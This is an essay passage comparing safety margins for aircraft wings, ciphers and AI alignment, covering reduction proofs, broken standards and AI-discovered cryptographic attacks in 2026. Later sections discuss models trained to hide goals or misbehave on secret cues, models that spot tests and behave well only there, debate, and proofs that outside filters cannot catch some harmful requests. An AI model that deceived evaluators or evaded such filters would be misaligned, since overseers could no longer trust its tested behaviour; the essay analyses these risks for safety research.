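Aircraft engineers begin with the limit load, the largest load they expect the structure to meet in service. For a large airliner this includes severe gusts and a pull-up at 2.5 times the force of gravity or more. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by a safety factor, which US and European rules both set at 1.5. At the limit load the structure may bend, but any permanent deformation must be harmless. It must carry the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

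Manufacturers demonstrate this with calculations and tests, and some also bend a complete wing until it breaks. In January 1995 Boeing broke the wings of a 777 test airframe at about 154% of limit load. Airbus did the same test on the A380 in February 2006, and the wing failed at about 147%, slightly below the requirement. Airbus reinforced the wing and showed by analysis that it then met the requirement, and regulators certified the aircraft that December. Both wings broke within a few per cent of the target, which is good evidence that engineers can predict a wing's strength accurately.

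The theory behind such margins treats load and strength as two quantities that both vary. Some wings are a little weaker than others, and some meet worse weather. A structure is reliable to the extent that its strength *S* is likely to exceed the largest load *L* it ever meets. If the two are independent and each follows a bell curve, the probability of survival is

*R* = Φ( (*μ*_S − *μ*_L) / √(*σ*_S² + *σ*_L²) ).

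Here *μ* is an average, *σ* is a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), and Φ(*x*) is the share of the area under a bell curve to the left of the point *x* standard deviations above its average.

Suppose the largest load in a wing's life averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the wing's strength averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The difference between strength and load then has a standard deviation of 0.10, the square root of 0.08² + 0.06². The average strength exceeds the average load by five of these standard deviations, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation of the load doubles, the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 580, even though the average strength is still 1.5 times the average load.

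A safety factor therefore means little unless you know how much load and strength vary. Aircraft makers measure both by recording gusts and manoeuvres in flight and testing samples of metal and composite. If losing a part would make the whole structure fail, they must design it using a strength value that at least 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. US authorities settled on the factor of 1.5 in the 1930s without deriving it from the formula, and decades of service have supported it.

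### What each margin covers

A structural factor mostly covers variation that engineers have already measured. Next year's gusts will resemble last year's, and gusts are not aimed at the weakest part of the aircraft. A cipher's margin has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The load on a cipher is the best attack that anyone will devise while it is in use, and past attacks are a poor sample of future ones, since each new one depends on who is looking and with what tools. No one can estimate a *σ* for future attacks, so the formula yields no probability for AES, however many rounds it has. Cryptographers also cannot test a full cipher to destruction as Boeing tested a wing. After breaking seven rounds, they still have to argue about how much protection the remaining rounds add, as engineers would if they had broken only a thinner wing.

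A structural safety factor also fails against a danger that the measurements did not cover, which limits the contrast with ciphers. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight, though the manufacturer had designed the cabin to withstand more than twice its working pressure. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal, and the extra strength against a single heavy load did not prevent this. Similarly, extra rounds in a cipher do not protect a program that leaks the key through its timing.

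### Margins for AI systems

A safety margin for an AI system would need a scale from safe to unsafe that shows both where the system is and where it would fail. AI developers have something like this for dangerous capabilities. Their safety frameworks set thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Because models can improve between tests, developers add a buffer by testing early and often. Anthropic's first policy of this kind, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods.

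Compute is easy to measure, but it is only an input. A fourfold increase may add little to a dangerous skill or carry the model well past the threshold, and nobody can reliably predict which. Test scores give only a lower bound on what a model can do. An evaluator who had accepted the first answer Anthropic's model gave on AES, before a researcher pressed it, would have overestimated the distance to the threshold. Even an accurate capability margin is not a margin of alignment, because it measures how much damage a model could do and doesn't measure whether the model would try.

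Tests on reduced-round ciphers suggest a more direct approach, deliberately making models worse. Researchers already train models to hide a goal or to misbehave on a secret cue, then check whether their tests detect it. They could also vary the amount of such training. Suppose an audit detects deception when 5% of a model's training examples reward it, but misses it at 1%. This would show how sensitive the audit is, but not how far an ordinary model is from deceiving anyone, because no one knows what percentage an ordinary model corresponds to. Seven-round AES is the real cipher with three rounds removed, so the two can be compared on one scale. But a model with planted deception may differ in kind from one that learned to deceive while training for something else.

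The load-strength formula also assumes that load and strength are independent, which looks doubtful for AI. Greater capability increases the load, since people give a more capable model harder tasks and more access, and a misaligned model could do more harm with them. It can also distort the measurement of strength if the model recognises tests and behaves well in them. To get a usable unit for the margin, researchers would have to show that models with lower test scores fail sooner, or under milder pressure, when in use. They would have to show this again for each more capable generation, and data on the failures that matter most would be too dangerous to collect.

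## Security proofs that rest on unproved assumptions

A record of failed attacks covers only attacks that people have tried, and a margin covers only somewhat better versions of them. Cryptographers also want protection against attacks nobody has thought of. For most modern methods of agreeing on keys and signing messages, they seek it through a reduction proof, which shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe to be hard. That belief, called the hardness assumption, remains unproved.

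### How a reduction works

Menezes (2012), in *Another Look at Provable Security*, lists three ingredients: a definition of the attacker's abilities and goals, a statement of the assumptions, and the reduction that connects them. One of the simplest examples is a signature scheme that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published in 1993. It uses a function *f* that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can reverse. It also uses a hash function *h*, which turns a message of any length into a random-looking number. The signature on a message *m* is the number *s* for which *f*(*s*) = *h*(*m*). Anyone can check a signature, but only the key's owner should be able to produce one. The proof has four steps:

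1. Define the game. The attacker may ask for hash values and for signatures on any messages, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the owner never signed.
2. Assume that some attacker wins with probability *ε*.
3. Turn that attacker into a solver for the hard problem, which is to reverse *f* at a given number *y* without the secret key. The solver runs the attacker and plays the part of the hash function. For each new message it picks a random *s* and gives *f*(*s*) as the hash value, so it already knows the signature if the attacker asks for it. For one message, chosen at random, it gives *y* instead. If the attacker forges a signature on that message, the forgery is the answer to the hard problem.
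4. Conclude that if nobody can reverse *f*, nobody can forge signatures.

The attacker cannot tell which hash value the solver planted. If it asks for *q* of them, including the one for the message it forges, it picks the planted one with probability 1/*q*. So

*ε*(forge) ≤ *q* × *ε*(reverse *f*),

where each *ε* is a probability of success and the solver takes about as long as the attacker.

In the third step, the solver makes up the hash values, so the proof covers only attackers who use *h* as a sealed box that returns random numbers. Cryptographers call this extra assumption the random oracle model. In reality, *h* is a public function that attackers can study and run for themselves.

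### What a loose reduction costs

The factor *q* matters in practice because attackers compute hash values on their own machines and might compute 2^60 of them. If reversing *f* takes 2^128 operations, the inequality then guarantees only that forgery takes about 2^68, so the reduction loses 60 of the 128 bits of security. Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a better proof for the version based on RSA, a long-established public-key method, in which the factor is roughly the number of signatures the attacker gets from the key's owner. With 2^30 signatures, the guarantee for the same scheme rises to 98 bits.

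A loose reduction may therefore reflect a weak proof or a weak scheme, and often nobody knows which. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes a case where the scheme was weak: MQDSS, a signature scheme in NIST's post-quantum contest. Its designers proved that its security follows from a hard problem about quadratic equations, but only for sufficiently large keys, without saying how large. They then chose key sizes as if the reduction lost no security. In 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha found an attack that did not contradict the theorem but could forge a signature in 2^95 operations, although the designers had claimed 128-bit security, or about 2^128 operations.

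Theorems of this kind describe what happens as keys grow without limit, so they may guarantee nothing at the key sizes used in practice. People concluded from one such theorem that a well-known pseudorandom bit generator could safely produce nine bits per step with a 768-bit key. Koblitz and Menezes put those numbers into one version of the proof and found that it guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number, so it covered no possible attacker. They also report that standards bodies generally ignore this loss of guaranteed security when they choose key sizes.

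### False assumptions, wrong proofs and missing attacks

A reduction also gives no protection if the supposedly hard problem turns out to be easy. Koblitz and Menezes list an encryption scheme whose designers claimed at least 80 bits of security, based on the difficulty of a new problem about equations. Other researchers recovered its private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another. In 2013 cryptographers began building schemes on a new construction called multilinear maps, and attackers refuted all four variants of its main assumption.

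The evidence for an assumption is again a record of failed attacks, so a reduction inherits the weaknesses of that kind of evidence. A reduction helps most when many schemes rely on the same simple problem, because attackers then concentrate on it. Few attackers work on an obscure problem that supports a single scheme. Koblitz and Menezes point out that anyone who solves such a problem may have little to show for it, since the designers can answer that the scheme itself hasn't been broken and prove it secure from a slightly different assumption. HAWK also relied on a new problem that few people had studied.

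A proof may also be wrong. OCB2 is a method for using a cipher such as AES to encrypt a message and protect it against alteration. It appeared in 2004 with a proof of security and became an international standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker who sees the encryption of one message, and already knows almost all of that message, can forge another. A longer *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) traced the flaw to one of the method's building blocks, which is secure only under certain restrictions. OCB2 did not always meet them, so the proof relied on a guarantee that did not apply.

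The first attack did not break the secrecy of messages. By mid-November 2018, Iwata had extended it to recover the messages themselves (*Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, 2018). Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying" but noted that a later version, OCB3, seemed safe.

The error in the OCB2 proof went unnoticed for 14 years. Koblitz and Menezes list ten major security proofs that contained errors, seven of them published at the field's two most prestigious conferences. They blame a publishing system in which cryptographers write to conference deadlines and put proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read. Researchers later repaired the proofs for some of these schemes, but users could not have known in advance which proofs would be repairable.

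Even a correct proof covers only the attacks that its game allows. The history of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, shows how hard it is to write a complete game. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that one of the ways TLS encrypts and authenticates data was secure, but his proof left out the padding that fills the last block. Two years later, attackers recovered text by observing whether a server rejected a message for bad padding or for a bad authentication code. The protocol's maintainers then made the two kinds of rejection look almost alike. In 2011 other cryptographers proved the revised version secure, on the explicit condition that attackers could not distinguish the rejections. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson distinguished them by measuring tiny differences in timing.

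Attacks that use timing, power consumption or error messages are called side-channel attacks. Cryptographers have tried to include them in the security game by assuming that no more than, say, half the bits of a key leak. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can guarantee such a limit, since leakage depends on the device and on how close the attacker gets to it.

The game can also differ from the real system in a detail that looks harmless. When two Bluetooth devices connect, each sends the other a point with two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and both then show a six-digit number for the owner to compare. Yehuda Lindell published a "rigorous proof" of this procedure's security in 2009. In the proof, the digits depended on both coordinates, but real devices computed them from *x* alone. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an intruder could replace *y* with zero without changing the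 digits. A quarter of the time, both devices then agreed on a key that the intruder knew.

### The dispute over "provable security"

In the late 1990s, the cryptographer Victor Shoup wrote that a reduction leaves attackers no option but "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem". Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes challenged this confidence in *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), first posted in 2004. They argue in the published version that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and can mislead. The journal printed an *Editor's Note* (2007) with the paper, acknowledging that some cryptographers thought it did not belong there.

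Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs force designers to be precise, rule out whole categories of attack and sometimes expose a weak point in a design. But they object to the word "proof", because outsiders take it to mean certainty and may stop looking for flaws. They would prefer "argument", because people are more likely to question something called an argument.

The best-known reply came from Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, who called the critique "reactionary". In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) argues that rigour matters more in cryptography than in any other discipline because attackers deliberately do what designers did not expect, which makes a designer's intuition a poor guide. He also argues that, although cryptographers have to assume something, a simple assumption is easier to judge than the assumption that a whole scheme is secure. For example, it is plausible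 that some processes are easy to run and hard to reverse. It is far less plausible that someone could prove a statement while revealing nothing except that it is true. A reduction shows that the first implies the second is possible for some hard problems, and without it nobody would have a reason to believe the second.

The argument became heated. After Koblitz wrote a further critique for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, the blog post *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007) listed letters of protest from Goldreich, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Krawczyk. Some theorists were more sympathetic, including Richard Lipton, who thought that Koblitz had made some serious points. In *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), Lipton told a story about a researcher with a formula meant to express the security of an operating system. Lipton showed him that every possible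 system satisfied the formula, so a correct proof of it would have given no evidence that the operating system was secure.

The record since then supports Koblitz and Menezes's view that an individual proof can guarantee little, but it doesn't show that designers would do better without proofs. They list failures among schemes that had proofs but give no matching count for schemes that had none, and unproved protocols also have a long history of being broken. When a scheme has a reduction, reviewers can sensibly spend less time on the attacks it excludes and more on its assumption, its security game and its arithmetic.

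### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

AI models have begun to attack the assumptions themselves. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* steps. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis says that the time must always grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. Computer scientists have used it to argue that many other problems have no fast solution.

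On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store an input on which the algorithm saves any work.

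Arguments that start from the hypothesis are still logically valid, but they no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions. The refutation has no practical effect on the original puzzle. But the ideas behind a refutation can apply to other problems, and CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices, slightly faster than exponential, that build on OpenAI's result.

### Lattices with and without structure

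Lattice cryptography underlies ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, a standard for signatures. It relies on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors. The attacker sees many linear equations in a list of secret numbers, each equation with a small random error added, and has to find the numbers. Without the errors, the attacker could solve the equations with school algebra.

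*On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024) presents Oded Regev's 2005 reduction for the learning with errors problem. The reduction shows that anyone who could solve typical, randomly generated cases could also use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. This is reassuring because keys are random, and random cases of a hard problem can be easy. But the reduction is very loose. Koblitz and Menezes report a loss of 2^504 for one reasonable choice of parameters. If someone solved the random cases in 2^128 operations, the reduction would give a lattice algorithm that takes 2^632, which is too slow to contradict the belief that those lattice problems are hard. Users of lattice schemes therefore rely on the record of failed attacks when they choose key sizes.

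The standards also use a more structured version of the problem, Module-LWE, which Wen and Zheng (2026) identify as the fundamental hardness assumption under both. Its equations combine *k* polynomials, each a list of *n* numbers, where *k* is called the rank. The structure makes keys smaller and computation faster, but also gives attackers something to exploit.

Bernstein had long warned about this. In June 2026, he pointed out on his blog (cr.yp.to, 2026) that a celebrated encryption system from 2009 used the same kind of polynomials and had since been broken by a fast quantum attack. He also criticised defenders of ML-KEM for narrowing their security claims to lattices of rank 2 or more. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that applies to some versions of the problem at any fixed rank. Unreleased Claude models found the algorithm, according to *Anthropic's quantum research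 is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026).

At fixed rank, the algorithm takes *n*^O(log *n*) operations, which is quasi-polynomial: it grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far slower than an exponential. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use *n* = 256, and 256^(log₂ 256) is only 2^64, but that figure leaves out the constant that the O hides in the exponent and the exponent's growth with the rank. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need far less work than that and are already far beyond what anyone can carry out.

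The stronger versions of the standards also increase *k* and keep *n* at 256, whereas the algorithm overtakes older attacks only when *n* is enormous. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises users of the standards to do nothing for now, though he thinks the standards' strength needs to be reassessed. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It recommends using the largest key sizes an application can support and encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

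Anthropic's algorithm depends on the polynomial structure, and confidence in unstructured lattices rose, partly because Anthropic had found no better attack on them. Their security had already come into doubt that August, when *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) announced a fast quantum algorithm for a different problem. Known reductions would have turned it into a fast attack on learning with errors, with or without the polynomial structure. Cryptographers worried for about a week before the claim looked "busted", as the podcast *Security Cryptography Whatever* (2026) put it. Because of the reductions, they had known at once how much depended on the claim and which paper to check.

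### Reductions for alignment

It is easy to write down a simple reduction for AI. Suppose a model behaves well in tests and badly in real use, and that people can recognise the bad behaviour when they see it. Then anyone could use the model to tell tests from real use, by giving it a situation and watching what it does. If *δ* is the greatest advantage that any system of similar ability has at telling the two apart, then

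rate of bad behaviour in use ≤ rate in tests + *δ*.

This reduction is correct and tight, but its assumption that *δ* is small looks false, because current models often recognise tests. The game also leaves out any bad behaviour too subtle for people to recognise.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published a more ambitious proposal, called debate, in 2018. Two strong AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, who may be a person. Suppose one model claims to have added up a million numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The model splits the list in half and states a subtotal for each half, and the judge checks that the subtotals add up to the claimed total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the other model points to it. They repeat the process on that half, and after 20 rounds only one number is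 left, which the judge looks up. A false total goes undetected only if the judge makes a mistake on an easy step or the other model fails to pick a half whose subtotal is wrong.

Debate therefore replaces trust in a strong model's answer with trust in the judge's small steps and in an opponent that is able and willing to find the error. Theorems about interactive proofs give this idea some support, because they show that a weak verifier can check answers to extremely hard problems by questioning a powerful prover it does not trust. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, recalls that OpenAI's alignment team was especially excited about this direction in 2022. He still hopes it will lead somewhere, but sees an obvious obstacle, because the theorems apply to precise mathematical statements and nobody knows how to turn "this AI will be nice" into one. A poor attempt could be as empty as the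 formula for Lipton's operating system.

In debate, the closest equivalent to a hard problem is defending a false answer against a capable opponent, and people have sometimes managed to do it. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described experiments with human debaters in which the dishonest side built long arguments that had to contain an error, but the honest side could not find it. The difficulty of finding the error therefore protects the liar, whereas hard problems in cryptography protect the defender. Later versions of debate try to exclude such arguments by adding assumptions about how the reasoning is organised.

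Tests with AI debaters have gone better. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people judged debates about stories they had not read and chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Those debaters could settle many points by quoting the story, which would not be possible in a dispute about a model's motives. Researchers have not spent decades trying to break debate's assumptions, as mathematicians have with the assumption that factoring is hard. The debaters that matter most would also be far stronger than any tested so far.

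Reductions can also show that a safety measure must fail. Many developers place a filter in front of a model to block harmful requests, and the filter is usually a much smaller model that takes less computation to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for some models, there are harmful requests that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. They also prove a similar limit on filters that check a model's answers. This limit holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but only for kinds of harm that are very hard to recognise.

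In both results, the hard problem is the time-lock puzzle, which someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. Anyone who built the filters that the theorems rule out could also solve such puzzles with less computation. The classic version requires squaring a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. In 1999 its co-inventor Ron Rivest published a puzzle meant to last 35 years, and in 2019 Bernard Fabrot solved it after about three and a half years of computing. He used faster hardware, not a shortcut, to carry out all of the roughly 80 trillion squarings. Factoring the product would provide a shortcut, so a large quantum computer would defeat this version, but cryptographers have proposed others.

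The hardness assumption is therefore much better tested here than in debate. The argument is weaker when applied to the models people use. Ball and colleagues prove that models with this flaw exist, but they don't show that any particular commercial model has it, and a filter that misses some harmful requests may still block most of them. But the theorem does rule out the claim that an outside filter makes any model safe, whatever goes on inside it. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to a model's internals.

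## Openness and secrecy as conditions for trust

Outsiders need to know how a cipher works to attack it, measure its security margin or check its proof. Most cryptographers therefore distrust any cipher whose designers keep it secret, and they usually cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from the nineteenth century.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in the *Journal des sciences militaires*. One was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By the system he meant the tables, code books and devices. The key had to stay secret, but also be easy to remember and change. Too many people in an army handle the equipment for it to stay secret, but two correspondents can replace a stolen key.

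Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, assumed in a 1949 paper that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to find out eventually.

Both men told designers what kind of enemy to plan for, without telling them to publish their designs. An army could follow Kerckhoffs's advice fully and still keep its manual secret, which is roughly what intelligence agencies do. The case for publication rests on a separate claim, that designers overlook their own mistakes and outsiders catch some of them. Support for that claim depends on how secret designs have fared once outsiders obtained them.

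### Secret designs that failed

Three well-known ones did badly.

- **A5/1** encrypted calls on GSM mobile phones. Its designers finished it in 1987 and kept it secret, but in 1999 Marc Briceno recovered the whole design from an ordinary handset. A year later Alex Biryukov, Adi Shamir and David Wagner showed that, after one large computation done in advance, a PC could find the key to a call in about a second. They needed the cipher's output from the first two minutes.
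- **MIFARE Classic** is a chip card that many transport systems adopted, including London's. In 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz photographed the chip's layers under a microscope and worked out much of its cipher, which has a key of only 48 bits. Researchers in Nijmegen then found how to recover keys in under a second. The manufacturer, NXP, sued to stop them publishing. A Dutch court refused, reasoning that any damage came from selling a flawed chip.
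- **TETRA** is a radio standard for police, armed forces and infrastructure operators. In 2023 the Dutch firm Midnight Blue revealed that it had extracted the secret ciphers from a radio. One of them, TEA1, shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it, so a laptop can break it in about a minute. The standards body, ETSI, attributed the weakness to export rules and rejected the term "back door". It later published the ciphers.

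In each case the secrecy ended when somebody bought the product and took it apart. Anyone with a similar budget could have done the same earlier and kept the results to themselves.

These cases show that an elementary weakness, such as a 32-bit key, can survive for decades when customers have to rely on the designers' assurances. They don't show that secret ciphers are usually weak, because they leave out secret ciphers that nobody has examined, and some that have been examined held up. Midnight Blue found no serious flaw in TEA2, the TETRA cipher reserved for European emergency services.

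### Three ciphers from the NSA

The NSA has more codebreaking experience than any public body, and its record is harder to read.

IBM designed the DES cipher in the 1970s with help from the NSA. The government published the algorithm but not the reasons for its substitution tables, and critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in them. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a chosen difference between two inputs spreads through a cipher. DES resisted it surprisingly well, while slightly altered versions were much easier to break. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the design team had known of the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After talks with the NSA, the team had kept quiet to avoid revealing the technique.

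According to a declassified NSA history, the agency helped strengthen the tables but also pushed for a 48-bit key before the two sides settled on 56 bits. The short key let a machine break DES in 1998. The same private talks therefore made the cipher stronger against an attack that no outsider knew about, but weaker against the well-known attack of trying every key. The critics were wrong about the tables, but they had no way to find that out for about 15 years.

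Skipjack was a 32-round NSA cipher designed for a government-backed encryption chip. It was classified, so in 1993 the government let five outside experts examine it in private, and they reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack. The NSA declassified it in June 1998. Within a year, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir had an attack on 31 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. By the Twofish team's measure, that is a safety factor of 1.03, lower than any AES finalist's. Nobody has broken all 32 rounds. The NSA may have known exactly how many rounds the cipher needed, or it may have been lucky, and the private review gave the public no way to tell which.

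Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, shows that publication isn't enough either. NIST published it as a standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of *sQ*, which is *Q* added to itself *s* times, and then takes its next secret number from *sP*. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

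*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

That person can guess the few missing digits, turn one output into the next secret, and predict everything that follows, including keys.

The NSA supplied the points without explaining where they came from. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out the danger in a short conference talk. Publication had therefore let outsiders find the problem within about a year, but NIST did not remove the method from the standard until 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden had made the suspicion hard to ignore. Companies had meanwhile built it into products. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced *Q* with a different point, turning one party's back door into the intruder's own.

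To outsiders, the NSA's help with DES looked much like its suspected sabotage of Dual_EC_DRBG. Each standard contained unexplained numbers from an agency that both protects codes and breaks them. Publication let people find the problem in Dual_EC_DRBG, but someone with the power to withdraw the standard still had to act on their findings.

### The findings of December 2026

The secret talks behind the December announcements began months earlier. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

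On 2 December, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI added that they had found the weaknesses separately, with unreleased models, and that the post-quantum standards do not have them. Both companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries.

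Nobody in authority named an affected algorithm. NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards, urged organisations to move to them much faster and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the older methods. It did not say which older methods were in doubt, so cryptographers tried to infer this from the official statements. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, studied the NSA's list of methods for operators to look for and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or badly weakened. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the larger alternatives on the list had already appeared in the NSA's earlier guidance. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes experts who know the answer but are sworn to secrecy, and who risk losing access to the biggest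 event in their field if they talk. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value.

The NSA had also asked the companies to pause their AI-powered cryptography research, and all three had done so, according to two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters for a story that ran as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's work came to a near standstill in November. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every lab had complied. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. The NSA is now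 considering further rules, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding.

### Should the research continue?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose an attack. But Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attack, and that no one can count on keeping a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument with approval in their joint statement, although according to Reuters both had already paused.

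The first argument for restriction is that an attack cannot be stolen if nobody has worked it out. US intelligence officials fear that China would steal this one, and a leaked attack would stay useful for years because replacing the affected methods everywhere will take that long. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adds that even designing new algorithms requires researchers to look for attacks, and that those attacks probably also work on older algorithms. He thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when".

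A pause gains only limited time. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, partly disagrees, arguing that governments can suppress this kind of mathematics in practice, but in this case only for between a few months and a year or two, until other laboratories catch up. In the meantime, defenders won't know what is going to break. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If so, Anthropic's pause of nearly two months has already used about two thirds of the lead.

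Withholding the details of a working attack looks right, and hardly anyone in the dispute objects to it. The pause in research is harder to defend, because everyone is being told to move to post-quantum algorithms. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice, since these algorithms are all relatively new. They need to be tested by attack more than the old ones do, but the models most capable of attacking them are apparently no longer being used for this. Anthropic's published work on lattices was a test of this kind. Pausing only the research on attacking old methods would keep most of the protection against theft, though Altman's point suggests that this research is hard to separate from research on attacking the new ones.

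Secrecy also weakens the evidence for every other scheme. In the earlier example, a cipher with a one-in-three chance of a serious flaw passed a review that would catch 90% of flaws, which left a 5% chance that it was flawed. This assumed that the reviewers would announce anything they found. If there is only an even chance that they would be allowed to, a flawed cipher has a 45% chance of prompting a public warning, and the probability of a flaw is still 22% if no warning appears. A rule that gives the NSA a first look would weaken outsiders' evidence in the same way, unless the agency committed to publishing within a fixed time. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody knows whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge there. Only people with access to classified files can say whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, and after DES it would be rash to assume that it didn't.

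### What outsiders can see of an AI model

By the standards of cryptography, the strongest AI models are closer to Skipjack than to AES.

- **Weights**, the numbers a model learns in training: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep those of their best models secret. Several other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs.
- **Training data**: almost everyone withholds it, including most developers who publish weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, is an exception.
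- **Reasoning**: many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI has mostly shown its users summaries since 2024, partly so that competitors cannot copy the full text.
- **Safeguards**: developers publish the rules they want a model to follow and reports of their own tests. They seldom give enough detail about the training or the filters for anyone to rebuild them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gave major developers an average of about 40 points out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before.

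Some outsiders see more than the public does. Government testers examine certain models before release, and the evaluation group METR has seen evidence which Anthropic withheld from the public. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than people know, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Such reviews may catch real problems, but the public learns neither the criteria nor the results, much as it had to take five experts' word about Skipjack.

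Outsiders would learn less from a model's published weights than they do from a published cipher. A student can follow the AES specification, which is a few dozen pages long, but nobody can read the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up a large model. Still, with the weights, outsiders could run far better tests and look for signs of deception inside the model.

### A Kerckhoffs test for alignment methods

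Kerckhoffs's advice to design a system that stays secure even if the enemy knows how it works applies to AI even where weights stay secret, because the enemy may be the model itself. Developers train models on internet text that includes research on how to detect a deceptive model, and many models can also search the web. An alignment method meets this standard if it still works on a model that has read a full description of it.

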